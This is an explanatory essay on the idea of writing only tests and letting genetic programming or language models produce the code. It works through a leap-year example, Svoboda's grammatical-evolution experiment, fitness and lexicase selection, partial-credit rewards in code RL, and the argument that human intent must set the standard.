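# Whether tests can replace programming: genetic programming and the human statement of intent

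## The proposal to write only the tests

Genetic programming is a technique for breeding computer programs. A computer starts with a population of random programs, scores each one, and makes the next generation by altering and recombining the programs that scored well. The scores could come from automatic tests, which programmers already write to run a piece of code and check its results. If that works, people might write only the tests and leave the programming to the computer.

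Alan Kay, who led the design of the programming language Smalltalk, raised the idea on 15 August 2003 on the mailing list for Squeak, a version of Smalltalk. If unit tests are worth having, Kay (2003) asked in *Another general question to the list*, "shouldn't we try to generate the method code directly from them?" He imagined a language for stating "the criteria to be achieved" and a system that would try to write code to meet them. He wrote that the idea had "surfaced numerous times" over the previous 40 years, and asked whether anyone knew of interesting current work.

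Denker (2003), replying in the same thread, pointed to something called "XGP - eXtreme Genetic Programming". Denker did not describe it but said that Ward Cunningham, the inventor of the wiki and an early advocate of writing tests before code, "seems to do some work in that direction". The question reminded O'Keefe (2003) of Udi Shapiro's work in the 1980s, which let a programmer write code by debugging the empty program. Another subscriber, Steve (2003), remembered demonstrations by John Koza, the researcher who did most to establish genetic programming. Steve added that some developers already work like natural selection without knowing it, because they write a thorough unit test and then keep trying "solutions" until one passes, "without thinking about the domain".

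Two proposals in 2003 combined unit tests with genetic programming. SourceForge's *Unit Test-based Genetic Programming* (2003) describes a project, registered in February, in which the developer specifies unit tests and the tool evolves Java software that passes them. In May, the programmer Gene Michael Stover went further in *Genetic Programming for Entire Applications* (2003), predicting that within a few years genetic programming would produce much of the code in whole applications, with tests as its requirements.

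Five years later, a blogger had the same idea. In *Coding is dead, long live unit testing*, Hickman (2008) argued that a test suite ought to cover every requirement and serve as the contract for the software. Why, then, "double your effort" by writing the code as well? Hickman wondered whether a "genetic software generation algorithm" could do it.

On 1 April 2014, Google's testing blog announced such a tool as an April Fools' joke. Silveira (2014), in *The Real Test Driven Development*, invited readers to "write only the tests and have the computer write the code for you". Several commenters could not tell it was a joke, and others asked to join the trial. The next day an anonymous commenter linked to a real paper on generating code from tests, *Test-Driven Synthesis* by Perelman, Gulwani and colleagues (2014), which was due at a conference that June. The commenter regretted not having achieved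 hundredfold gains in productivity with the real method.

### One small function

Suppose someone wants a function, `leap`, that takes a year and returns "yes" if it is a leap year and "no" if it is not. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program and compares the result with the required one. For example, a unit test could check that `leap(2024)` returns "yes". An input and its required output form a test case. Four test cases are enough to start with: `leap` must return "yes" for 2024 and 2000, and "no" for 2023 and 1900.

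In test-driven development the programmer writes the tests before the function exists, one at a time. Wells (2000) has the programmer write one test, then the simplest code that passes it, then a second test, then just enough code to pass that one too, "but no more!" A function that always answers "yes" passes the 2024 test. It fails the 2023 test, so the programmer changes the rule to "divisible by 4". That rule also works for 2000 but fails on 1900, and a programmer who knows the calendar then writes the actual rule, under which a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

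The software engineer Kent Beck usually gets the credit for test-driven development. In a passage in Wikipedia's *Test-driven development*, he traces it to an old programming book, which advised taking the input tape, typing the expected output tape by hand, and programming until the real output matched. Writing code until the test passes can be repetitive, and the University of Manchester's *Test-Only Development* gives the proposal to automate this step its name.

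Program synthesis means building a program automatically from a specification, which is any checkable statement of what the program must do. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe the specification as an expression of the user's intent and list several forms it can take, including a logical formula, a reference program and a set of input and output pairs. A formula for `leap` would specify the answer for every year, while the four tests specify it for only four. When the specification consists of examples, researchers call the approach programming by example. *Kontinuierliche Programmsynthese*, a research group's page at the University of Siegen, links this approach to test-driven development, since each example can be read as a unit test that drives the writing of the code.

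Somebody also has to know that 1900 was not a leap year. The test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right. It can be a person, a formula or an older program that people trust. For most business software it is a person, and the job is harder than it looks. Cunningham described a project of 50 people to the journalist Jon Udell, who published the conversation eleven days before Kay's message. Udell's *Test-driven development* (2003) reports that the project's ten business analysts had to work out test cases in spreadsheets, and at first found the request absurdly easy. The woman who wrote the first spreadsheet expected it to take a few minutes, but it took her a day, because once she began writing out the details she wanted them to be right.

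Genetic programming is one method of program synthesis. To evolve `leap`, a person first chooses building blocks: the year `y`, whole numbers, comparisons, the remainder after division (`mod`) and the word `and`. The first population consists of random combinations of these, most of them useless. The system runs every program on the four test years, and the number of tests a program passes is its fitness. Selection then picks parents at random, favoring the fitter ones. Mutation replaces a random part of a parent with new random code. For example, turning the 4 in `y mod 4 = 0` into 100 produces a program that passes two tests where its parent passed three, so its line will probably die out. Crossover replaces a part of one parent with a part of another.

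| Year | Required answer | Parent: `y mod 4 = 0` | Parent: `y > 1950 and y > 7` | Child: `y > 1950 and y mod 4 = 0` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no | no | yes | no |
| 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2000 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1900 | no | yes | no | no |
| Tests passed | | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The second parent contains a useless condition, `y > 7`, which is true of all four years. Crossover happens to replace that condition with the whole of the other parent. The child passes every test, so the run stops, but it wrongly classifies 1948 as a common year and 2100 as a leap year.

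### Acceptable programs and passing programs

Two sets of programs help explain what went wrong. The first, *A*, contains every possible program that the person who asked for `leap` would accept. This set is the person's intent. It holds many programs, partly because one can write the same rule in countless ways, and partly because people do not care about every input. For example, 1500 was a leap year in the Julian calendar that Europe then used, but it is not one if today's rule is extended backwards. Somebody who wants to print next year's diary would accept a program that gives either answer for 1500, but a historian might not. Two people can therefore make the same request in the same words and have different sets in mind.

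The tests pick out another set. With test inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and required outputs *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it is

*P* = { programs *p* such that *p*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *n* }.

*P* is the set of programs that pass every test in the suite. If every test is correct, meaning that the person would reject any program that fails it, then *P* contains all of *A* and is usually much larger. Adding a test either shrinks *P* or leaves it unchanged. Programs in *P* but not in *A* are a problem because they pass every test and the person would still reject them. The evolved `leap` is one of these. An incorrect test excludes programs the person would accept. If the suite required "yes" for 1900, *P* would exclude every program that follows the real calendar, and no search within *P* could find one.

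Błądek, Krawiec and Swan (2018) write in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* that conventional genetic programming "can guarantee only" that its programs pass the tests supplied. Gaelli (2003) had earlier written on the Squeak list that unit tests concern particular instances, whereas the program has to define the behaviour of all instances. Gaelli suggested evolving the program and its tests together, with the tests growing from specific cases into more abstract assertions.

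Gaps in a test suite are also ambiguous. Wells remarks that inputs with undefined results will be "conspicuously absent" from the tests. A colleague who reads the tests can guess why 1500 is missing, but an automatic search that works from the tests alone cannot distinguish an input that doesn't matter from one that was forgotten.

### Three claims in one proposal

Kay's question bundles together three claims, and they can fail separately:

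- *Guidance*: test results carry enough information to steer a search towards a working program.
- *Discovery*: the search will reach a program that passes all the tests, at a cost somebody can afford.
- *Sufficiency*: a program that passes all the tests is one the person wanted.

Guidance concerns how the search moves toward *P*, discovery concerns whether it reaches *P*, and sufficiency is the claim that the program it finds in *P* is also in *A*.

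A commenter on Hickman's post called Dan objected that a bare pass or fail cannot guide evolution, which needs to compare imperfect programs and see which is closer to the goal. In reply, a commenter called Fleejay proposed counting the tests passed, but conceded that this would not work with only a few tests, or with tests that contradict one another. Stover had similarly argued in 2003 that a large application would need "tons & tons" of tests, each of some tiny thing, and that it would then not matter that some of them were pass or fail, because small improvements would still show up in the total. The `leap` example has rather few tests by this standard, with only five possible scores.

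Dan doubted discovery too, arguing that the number of possible programs is so large that finding anything non-trivial would take huge computing resources. Stover proposed making the search smaller. A program that queries a database, for example, would be evolved from pieces that fit together into valid queries, rather than from single characters. Human programmers would also divide the application into clearly defined components, evolve those in parallel, and write a little code to join them. This may well be good engineering, but it brings back a fair amount of human design that the slogan of writing only the tests leaves out.

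Sufficiency got the least attention, perhaps because the proposal tends to assume it. Hickman's argument starts from a "fully specified" test suite. With such a suite, *P* and *A* coincide, so sufficiency is not in question. But the four tests for `leap` are not such a suite, and hardly any real one is. Stover saw how much was missing, and guessed that an average requirement in ordinary language might become 100 or 1,000 tests, which would put a whole application anywhere from the low thousands to the low millions. He thought this manageable because tests are short and many could come from shared libraries, but he still held that the requirements in ordinary language "really are the definitive requirements". On that view, the tests are a translation of those requirements, and people can still question its accuracy.

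Brian Marick, a software tester whom Udell interviewed alongside Cunningham, reported a simple form of the objection: if a program passes 100 tests, how do you know it is what you really want? He considered such arguments pointless because, although in strict logic a suite is still "just a bunch of examples", in practice people were learning to choose tests good enough to lead a programmer to the right program. This seems right about test-driven development, but it is awkward for Kay's proposal, because Marick's tests are sufficient *for a programmer*. When the 1900 test fails, a person remembers the calendar and writes a rule that also gets 2100 right. The knowledge that moves the program from *P* into *A* is in the programmer's head, not in the suite. If a search that receives only a score replaces the programmer, that knowledge has to come from somewhere else.

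Language models, not genetic programming, became the usual way to produce code automatically. They are trained on enormous amounts of text and code, and write programs in response to a request. In September 2026, AI agents opened 110 million pull requests (proposed changes to code) on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software. This was over 40 percent of the total, up from 17 percent in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. At Google, AI generated 75 percent of new code by April 2026, with engineers approving it, according to a statement by the company's chief executive reported in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

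This changes guidance and discovery a great deal, because a language model does not need to reach `leap` by way of `y > 1950`. It does not change sufficiency, because *P* depends only on the tests. A program that passes them is in *P*, whether evolution, exhaustive enumeration or a language model produced it, and passing gives no assurance about *A*. The search method does affect which member of *P* is returned, and here a language model has a large advantage. Given the four tests and the name `leap`, it will almost certainly write the full calendar rule, because that rule appears so often in the code it learned from. Its program will then give the right answer for 2100, though no test requires it. For a function that computes refunds under one company's unwritten policy, there may be no such code to learn from. Companies do not treat machine-written code as finished when it arrives. Chen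 and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found in data from 718 firms that agents shifted the bottleneck to code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

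## How tests steer an evolutionary search

In 2017 Svoboda, a bachelor's student at Brno University of Technology, tried to automate test-driven development with genetic programming. In *Automating Test Driven Development with Grammatical Evolution*, Svoboda wrote four unit tests for `array_filter`, a function in the programming language PHP, and had a computer evolve the code. `array_filter` takes an array (a list of values) and a filter, a small function that returns yes or no for a single value. It returns an array of the values that get a yes. With the filter "greater than zero", [-10, -1, 3, 5] becomes [3, 5].

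### From a list of integers to a program

Svoboda used grammatical evolution, a kind of genetic programming in which mutation and crossover change lists of integers rather than code. A grammar, the set of rules that determines which programs the search can build, translates each list into a program. Wherever the grammar offers a choice, the system takes the next integer in the list, divides it by the number of options and uses the remainder to pick one, counting from 0.

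Svoboda (2017), in *Implementation of Grammatical Evolution System*, the thesis that accompanies the paper, works through a small case. In its grammar an expression is either "( expression operator expression )" or a variable. The operators are `+`, `-` and `*`, and the variables are `x` and `1`. The list 4, 1, 0, 5, 3, 1 then turns into a formula as follows:

| Integer | Options | Remainder | Result so far |
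|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | ( expression operator expression ) |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | ( variable operator expression ) |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | ( x operator expression ) |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | ( x * expression ) |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | ( x * variable ) |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | ( x * 1 ) |

The PHP grammar works in the same way. A statement in the main body of the function can do one of five things: create an empty array, add an item to it, loop over the input, check a condition, or return the array. Each list had 40 integers. If the integers ran out before the program was complete, the system reread the list from the start. After several rereadings, it stopped and assigned a very bad score.

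A run began with 200 random lists. The system turned each one into a PHP file, ran the four tests on it with PHP's usual testing tool, and logged the expected and actual outputs wherever they differed. From these it calculated a score, where 0 was perfect. It chose each parent by tournament selection, which meant drawing five candidates at random and taking the one with the best score. Crossover cut the lists of two parents and joined the front of one to the back of the other. Mutation then gave each integer a 15 percent chance of changing to a random value. The cycle repeated until a program scored 0.

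Svoboda ran the experiment 100 times, and every run succeeded. The average run took 20.9 generations and 89.9 seconds. The slowest needed 104 generations, while in the luckiest runs a correct program was already present in the random starting population. Most runs ended with something like this:

```php
function array_filter($input, $filter) {
    $output = [];
    foreach ($input as $item) {
        if ($filter($item)) {
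            $output[] = $item;
        }
    }
    return $output;
}
```

The code creates an empty array, goes through the input, adds each item that the filter accepts, and returns the result. A person would write much the same code. Some runs left junk in the function that didn't affect the test results, such as a second line creating the empty array or code after the `return` that could never run.

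The result differs slightly from PHP's built-in *array_filter*. According to its manual page, the built-in version keeps each value's original position in the array. It would return 3 and 5 at positions 2 and 3, with a gap before them, so strictly speaking it would not return the [3, 5] that the third test requires.

### Turning failed tests into distances

The score adds up how far the program's output was from the required output in each test. For a program *p* and *t* tests,

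*f*(*p*) = dist(*e*₁, *a*₁) + dist(*e*₂, *a*₂) + … + dist(*e*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *e* is the expected value and *a* the actual one. For two numbers the distance is the absolute difference. For two pieces of text it is the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other. Two truth values are either equal, at distance 0, or different, at some fixed distance. For arrays, the system compares the items pair by pair and adds up the distances, after padding the shorter array with empty values.

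It helps to work this out by hand for two bad programs, one that always returns an empty array and one that returns its input unchanged. A missing item counts as 0.

| Input | Required output | Distance if the program returns [] | Distance if it returns the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| [] | [] | 0 | 0 |
| [-10, -5, -3, -1] | [] | 0 | 10 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 19 |
| [-10, -1, 3, 5] | [3, 5] | 3 + 5 = 8 | 13 + 6 + 3 + 5 = 27 |
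| [1, 20, 42] | [1, 20, 42] | 1 + 20 + 42 = 63 | 0 |
| Sum | | 71 | 46 |

Each program passes two of the four tests, so counting passed tests ranks them equally. A tournament that compares their distances selects the program that returns its input. That preference is useful here because a program in Svoboda's grammar has to loop over the array and copy every item to return its input, so it already has the loop and lacks only the condition inside it. The program that returns an empty array may have no loop.

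A search needs such gradations because selection has no other basis for choosing between programs. If all the wrong programs tie, a tournament picks its winner at random, and the next generation is no more promising than the last. The result of a tournament depends only on which program has the better score, so a gap of 71 to 70 has the same effect as a gap of 71 to 46.

The ranking depends on which numbers the tester happened to choose, though. If the second test had used [-100, -50, -30, -10], the copying program would score 217, and the empty array would win with the same 71 as before. The distance measures how wrong the outputs are, which is only loosely related to how much of the program still needs to change.

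It also depends on the formula. The thesis describes the same experiment under a different rule, which gives any array of the wrong length a fixed penalty *C*. Both bad programs return an array of the wrong length in exactly two tests, so under that rule they tie at 2*C*. A person has to decide what counts as nearly right, because the tests don't specify it.

### When a test can only pass or fail

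Many tests, such as whether a login works, only pass or fail, so the search can't measure how close a program came to passing. It can still count how many tests pass, as the commenter Fleejay suggested to Hickman, but that count may hardly change.

GenProg, an automated program repair tool based on genetic programming, illustrates the problem. It takes a faulty program with some tests that the program passes and at least one that it fails, then evolves changes to the code, scoring each by a weighted count of passed tests. Ding (2020), in *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair*, explains that in practice many different changes get the same score, which leaves the search on "large, flat plateaus". Often only one test reveals the bug, so there may be no score between the original program's and a finished repair's. GenProg can combine several edits, but most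 of its repairs come down to one, as one would expect if half-finished repairs earn no higher score.

Ding and colleagues had earlier tried to give the search more information. They recorded which regularities held while each candidate ran, such as a variable never becoming negative, and favored candidates that behaved unusually. This distinguished between candidates that the tests scored alike, but the search didn't find repairs more often or more quickly to a statistically significant degree, so finer distinctions aren't enough if they have little to do with progress toward a repair.

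The same difficulty occurs in training language models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. For programming problems, the usual reward is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The obvious remedy is to use the share of tests passed as the reward.

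Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared partial credit with all-or-nothing rewards on three small models, with 16 attempts per problem. In their main setup, partial credit sped up learning at first, but the advantage faded. At the end of training, one model solved 44.2 percent of new problems on the first attempt with partial credit and 46.4 percent with all-or-nothing rewards. Another solved 40.9 percent with partial credit and 40.6 percent with all-or-nothing rewards.

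The partial scores varied plenty, so a lack of gradation was not the problem. To find the cause, Li and colleagues looked at 392 problems on which every attempt had failed. They had a stronger language model sort the failures into near misses, which needed a small fix, and dead ends, which used the wrong approach. Both kinds appeared on 318 problems, and on 116 of those the best dead end passed more tests than the best near miss. For one problem, a program had to compute, for every position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers and give its remainder after division by 12,345. A program that multiplied everything into one gigantic number and then divided passed 84 percent of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program used a better approach but contained a mistake and scored lower. Training on these scores pushes the model towards the first program's approach.

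Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, attribute part of the trouble to the number of easy tests. On 53 percent of the problems in one large collection, over nine tenths of the tests were ones their model already passed more than 80 percent of the time. When every test counts equally, these easy tests outweigh the few hard ones. Wang and colleagues gave less weight to tests that resembled many others in difficulty and more to tests the model rarely passed, and kept a separate reward for passing every test. This improved first-attempt success by up to 8.83 percentage points over the methods they compared it with.

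Li and colleagues also gave harder tests more weight, but saw no benefit. The two results may not conflict, because Li and colleagues fixed the weights in advance, whereas Wang and colleagues recalculated them as the model improved and combined them with the reward for full success. Either way, partial credit helps only if someone designs it carefully.

### Choosing parents one test at a time

Genetic programming has another answer to the problem of adding up test results, which is not to add them up. Lexicase selection chooses each parent by going through the tests one at a time. Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, set out the procedure:

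1. Start with the whole population as candidates and put the tests in random order.
2. Take the first test and discard every candidate except those with the smallest error on it.
3. If one candidate is left, it becomes the parent. Otherwise repeat with the next test.
4. If several candidates are still tied after the last test, pick one of them at random.

Lexicase selection shuffles the tests again for every parent. If a population consists only of the two bad versions of `array_filter`, the test with the empty input never separates them, so the choice depends on which of the other three tests comes first. The program that returns an empty array has the smaller error on two of these and the copying program on one, so lexicase selection would choose the first program two times in three and the copying program one time in three. Tournament selection, which Svoboda used, would choose the copying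 program every time if both took part and were compared on summed distances. Both programs are useful to the search, because one is right whenever the filter rejects everything and the other whenever it accepts everything.

Helmuth and colleagues call such programs specialists and give a more extreme example. The target is the formula *y* = *x*₁² − *x*₂, with three test cases. One candidate is off by 7, 12 and 8.5, for a total error of 27.5. Another is off by 103 on the first case, crashes on the second, which adds a penalty of a million, and is off by only 0.01 on the third. Its total error is 1,000,103.01, so any ranking by total error would put it far behind, even though it may contain something useful that the mediocre candidate lacks. Lexicase selection picks it over the other whenever the third case comes first, because the procedure then stops before considering the case that makes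 it crash.

A program with a high total error can still produce children that solve the problem. In one earlier run, which evolved a program to replace spaces in a text with line breaks, 45 different solutions appeared in the same generation. All 45 were children of one parent, whose total error put it in the worst quarter of its generation. The grandparent had ranked near the very bottom.

Because a single run may be unrepresentative, Helmuth and colleagues tested the idea on eight problems based on textbook exercises. Before each round of selection, they removed the programs with the worst total error, from a tenth of the population up to nine tenths. On all eight problems, lexicase selection found fewer solutions as they removed more programs. The removals had no significant effect on tournament selection on any problem, because it rarely chose those programs anyway. Lexicase selection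 took only 7.9 percent of its parents from the worse half of the population, compared with 3.3 percent for tournament selection, so a small minority of parents seems to have made much of the difference.

Helmuth and colleagues leave open the question of how specialists turn into a program that passes every test. *Particularity* (2023) describes specialists as sometimes "atrociously bad" on most tests, but points out that over many rounds the random order of the tests also favors good performance on every pair and every larger group of tests. A child that inherits two separate skills would then have an advantage whenever the tests for both come up early.

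Lexicase selection may not be the only way to get this benefit. In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) studied symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. They ran ordinary tournaments but scored each generation on a random tenth of the cases. The results were about as good as those of a lexicase variant made for such problems, the population became more varied, and the runs were much faster. Because the sample changes each generation, a program that is good at only some of the cases occasionally wins a tournament. It is uncertain whether this carries over to programs with loops and conditions, since Geiger and colleagues tested only formulas, and lexicase selection had its clearest successes with programs.

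All of these methods work better with more tests than Svoboda's four. In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) used a form of lexicase selection that uses a quarter of the examples in each generation. It solved 14 benchmark tasks instead of 17 when they cut the examples per task from 200 to 50.

### What the person supplied besides the tests

Svoboda's abstract says that developers' work "would no longer involve thinking about implementation details". In the experiment, however, much of that thinking had gone into the grammar. The grammar fixed the function's name and inputs, and it fixed the names of all the variables so that the search would not waste time inventing them. It allowed only the five kinds of statement listed above, and the finished function uses all of them, four as separate steps and the fifth as its loop. Svoboda suggests that the runs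 were short because the grammar "contains only rules necessary to create the target function".

The grammar printed in the thesis allows a rough estimate of how much this helped. To produce the function, a random list of integers must give the right choice at seven points, which have 2, 5, 2, 5, 4, 4 and 5 options. The product of these numbers is 8,000, so about one random program in 8,000 is correct, or slightly more if harmless extra lines are allowed. The evolutionary runs tried about 4,400 programs on average, so drawing programs blindly from the same grammar would have taken less than twice as many attempts.

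The run lengths are consistent with this. If every generation had the same chance of success, an average of 20.9 generations would imply a median of about 14, and the experiment's median was 14.5. That looks more like chance than steady improvement, although a population that quickly got halfway and then waited there for a chance success would produce similar figures. The experiment shows that a search can find this function from tests within this grammar, but it is weak evidence that the tests did much to steer the search.

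Grammars can be made more general by writing one for each type of data, instead of one for a single function, so that they can serve many different tasks. *Code Building Genetic Programming* (2020) describes this approach and its main alternative, which evolves programs in Push. Spector (2017) presents Push as a language for programs that evolve. It keeps a separate stack of values for each type of data. A number in the program goes onto the number stack, and an instruction to add takes the top two numbers off and puts their sum back. If the stack holds only one number, the instruction does nothing and the program continues.

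Almost any sequence of Push instructions will run, so crossover and mutation can cut and splice programs freely. Many of Svoboda's PHP candidates, by contrast, were broken, mostly because they used variables that did not exist yet, which a grammar of this kind cannot prevent. A person still has to choose the data types and instructions for Push, but can make the same choice for a whole range of problems.

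A richer grammar makes the search harder and also lets in programs that a narrow grammar keeps out. All four of Svoboda's tests use the same filter, "greater than zero". A function could therefore ignore the filter it receives, check `$item > 0` itself, and pass all four. This follows from the published tests, though Svoboda did not try it. Given a filter for even numbers, the function would still keep the positive ones. Svoboda's search could not produce it, because the grammar has no numbers or comparisons and the only condition it can build is a call to the supplied filter. In a richer grammar, ruling the function out would take a fifth test with a different filter.

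## The argument that a person must supply the intent

Whoever adds that fifth test has to know that `array_filter` is supposed to use the filter it receives. They can look this up in PHP's manual, but many programs have no manual, and sometimes nobody remembers what they are for.

Suppose a company has to replace a payroll program from 1987. Its authors have left and nobody can find a description of what it should do, but it still pays 1,400 people every month. A programmer studying the code notices that anyone hired before 1995 gets an extra half-hour's pay when a public holiday falls on a Sunday. This could come from an old union agreement, or it could be a mistake that the people who received the money had no reason to report. A language model or a genetic search could write the new program, but that program will either pay the extra half-hour or not.

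One argument that people must settle such questions has four premises:

1. A program is correct or incorrect only relative to a purpose.
2. A search needs a criterion for preferring one program to another.
3. Nothing in the search method or the programming language fixes which purpose that criterion should serve.
4. If the software is for people, the purpose is theirs.

Therefore the criterion must come from people.

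### Three possible conclusions

"Must come from people" can mean three things. In the strong sense, a person must write a full specification. In the middle sense, a person must give some information about the program, such as a request, a test or an answer to a question. In the weak sense, people need only be the source of the standard, however the machine obtains it.

The premises support only the weak conclusion, because they concern where the standard comes from, not how it reaches the machine. The middle conclusion requires the added premise that the machine cannot find the purpose in anything that already exists, such as an old program, a company's records or other people's code. The strong conclusion requires the further premise that a machine can do nothing useful with an incomplete statement.

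A story in Rapaport's *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs* (2019) gives some support to that further claim. Rapaport once did the morning paperwork at his wife's restaurant from her written instructions. The instructions had gaps, and to fill them he needed to know why he was doing each task. He concluded that a machine "cannot ask why, so its algorithm has to be completely detailed". That was a fair description of most software at the time, but a language model can fill many gaps from what it has learned, and a coding agent can ask the user about them.

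People leave things out even when they know exactly what they want. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to create a file at a certain location that omits the file's contents, owner and permissions. The user probably has some of these in mind, while others depend on the computer, which may have only a few accounts that could own the file. Councilman and colleagues define intent in a way that matches the set *A* above, and they expect even a good formal version of the request to allow some programs outside that set. A person may still get an acceptable program without having specified it fully.

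A defender of the strong conclusion could reply that the request plus its context amounts to a full specification. The word "specification" is loose enough to allow this: Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, found no single accepted meaning that survives close scrutiny. But if any sufficient hint counts as a full specification, the strong conclusion is the same as the middle one.

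### Correctness and purpose

Turner (2020) carefully defends the first premise in *Computational Intention*. Turner starts from the definition of the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. This definition is mathematics, and it becomes a specification only when someone gives it authority over a program. If the program then returns 3 for 12 and 18 instead of 6, the program has to change to match the definition.

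Turner also imagines someone who finds the same program on a piece of paper and does not know the language. This person runs it on various inputs and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. The same definition is now a theory of the program. If an output disagrees with it, the person revises the theory, whereas in the first story the program would be corrected.

The payroll programmer is in the same position as the person with the piece of paper. The rule "Staff hired before 1995 get an extra half-hour" correctly describes how the old program behaves, but that does not mean the new program should behave the same way.

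Defining a program's function as whatever it does, without reference to purpose, makes it hard to say when the program is faulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* considers a phone app that filters out nuisance calls and one day starts blocking the owner's contacts. If physical capacities determine function, blocking contacts is a new function, not a fault. The same account cannot distinguish what a phone is for from its side effects, such as getting warm during a long call.

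Rapaport objects that programs need no purpose. If someone intends a program to compute one function and it computes another, it is still a perfectly good algorithm, and a program that does arbitrary arithmetic "with no rhyme or reason" is still a program. This seems right, but it concerns what counts as a program, not whether a program is correct. Nobody could find a bug in the arbitrary arithmetic, because there is nothing it ought to have done instead. Rapaport also accepts that commercial programs have purposes, but adds that it may be difficult, or even logically impossible, to determine which function a program is supposed to compute. This would be a problem for the payroll team, who have little besides the intended function to check their program against.

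### Searches without a goal

Natural selection, on which genetic programming is modeled, seems to refute the second premise, because it has produced very complex organisms without aiming at any of them. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, point out that large organisms reproduce more slowly than single-celled ones, so pressure to reproduce hardly explains why they exist. They suspect that goals often hold a search back.

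Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a program for behaving differently from the programs before it. The novelty of a program *x* is the average distance between its behavior and that of its *k* nearest neighbors, which come from the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries:

*ρ*(*x*) = [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + dist(*x*, *μ*₂) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)] / *k*.

Lehman and Stanley tried this on simulated robots in mazes, defining a robot's behavior as the place where it ended up. A search that rewards robots for getting close to the exit can get stuck in a dead end near it. In one hard maze with such dead ends, that kind of search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search, which gave no reward for reaching the exit, succeeded in 39.

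Those robots ran on evolved neural networks. Lehman and Stanley then used genetic programming on 360 random mazes, with programs built from instructions such as turning, moving forward and checking for a wall. Novelty search again solved significantly more mazes than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit, and more than one that chose parents at random. None of the three did well on the longest mazes.

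Some critics say that novelty is just another objective. Lehman and Stanley answer that an objective describes where the search should go, whereas novelty depends on where it has already been. That difference is real, but the second premise requires only a criterion for preferring one program to another, and novelty is such a criterion. People's purposes also enter when somebody chooses which differences in behavior count and which instructions are available. In the 360 mazes, one instruction checked whether the exit lay roughly ahead. *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) notes that the system must also check each candidate against the goal to determine when to stop.

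A search can therefore explore without using the program's purpose, but it needs that purpose to choose a result. A novelty search for a payroll program would reward every new way of paying the staff, including paying everyone nothing or the same amount. The right program might turn up among thousands of others, but its novelty score would not identify it.

Some evolved programs never face such a check. In Tierra, an artificial world that Lehman and Stanley describe, programs copy themselves and compete for resources on a virtual computer. Parasites evolved there, followed by programs that were immune to them. A parasite in Tierra is software in the sense that a computer runs it. It can survive or die out, but it makes no sense to call it buggy, because it serves nobody's purpose. If somebody found a use for it, it could acquire a purpose and be judged by how well it served it, as bakers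 judge yeast even though nobody designed yeast for baking.

The website Picbreeder is a less extreme case. Visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like, and can continue from pictures that other visitors have published. Lehman and Stanley report that recognizable cars, faces and butterflies appeared this way, mostly from ancestors that looked like something else. When researchers set such pictures as targets, the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again. Nobody specified the butterfly, and its breeders may not have known they wanted one until they saw it, but people's tastes still decided which pictures were bred further. This fits the weak conclusion, though it is about as far from the strong one as a case with human involvement can be.

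### Purposes built into a language model

The third premise is plausible for a search that begins with random Push programs, but less so for a language model, which has learned from code that people wrote for their own purposes. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) considers a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the code a model typically writes returns 1, 2, 3, 4, which is probably what most people want. But someone who wanted to remove every number that occurs more than once would expect 1, 3, 4.

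Such defaults, like the calendar rule for `leap`, usefully bias the search. The third premise should therefore be that nothing in the search fixes the purpose except what people have already put there. This is still compatible with the weak conclusion, because the defaults come from people, though not from the person making the request. Having a model write the tests too would not change this, because the model would need a standard for the tests.

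A default can still be wrong for a particular user, and Lahiri argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. A model would not have learned about the half-hour, or the unwritten refund policy mentioned earlier, from other people's code. A typical payroll program would leave out the half-hour, and some of the longest-serving employees would earn slightly less.

### Goals that an agent chooses

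Coding agents are a problem for the fourth premise because they can set themselves goals. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six leading models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, with memory that persisted between cycles. OpenAI's two models started projects in every run, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 spent all its runs on questions about its own nature.

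In one run, OpenAI's o3 began exploring algorithms modeled on ant colonies, in which simulated ants mark good routes with a pheromone. It proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, so it traced the steps in text and found four bugs, including that it had left out the pheromone's evaporation.

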